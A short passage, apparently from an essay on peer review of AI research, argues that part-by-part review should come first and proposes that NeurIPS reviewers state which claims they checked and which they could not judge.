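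The proposals also depend on one another. Public evaluation records only what the reviewers noticed, so it helps little if none of them understood the audit rule. A registered report could give false reassurance if no technical reviewer read the prompts before approving the plan. Part-by-part review therefore seems the best place to start, and a conference could try a small version with little extra work. If the NeurIPS form asked reviewers to name the claims they had checked and the claims they couldn't judge, an official reading the published reviews could see whether anyone had looked at the third prompt.
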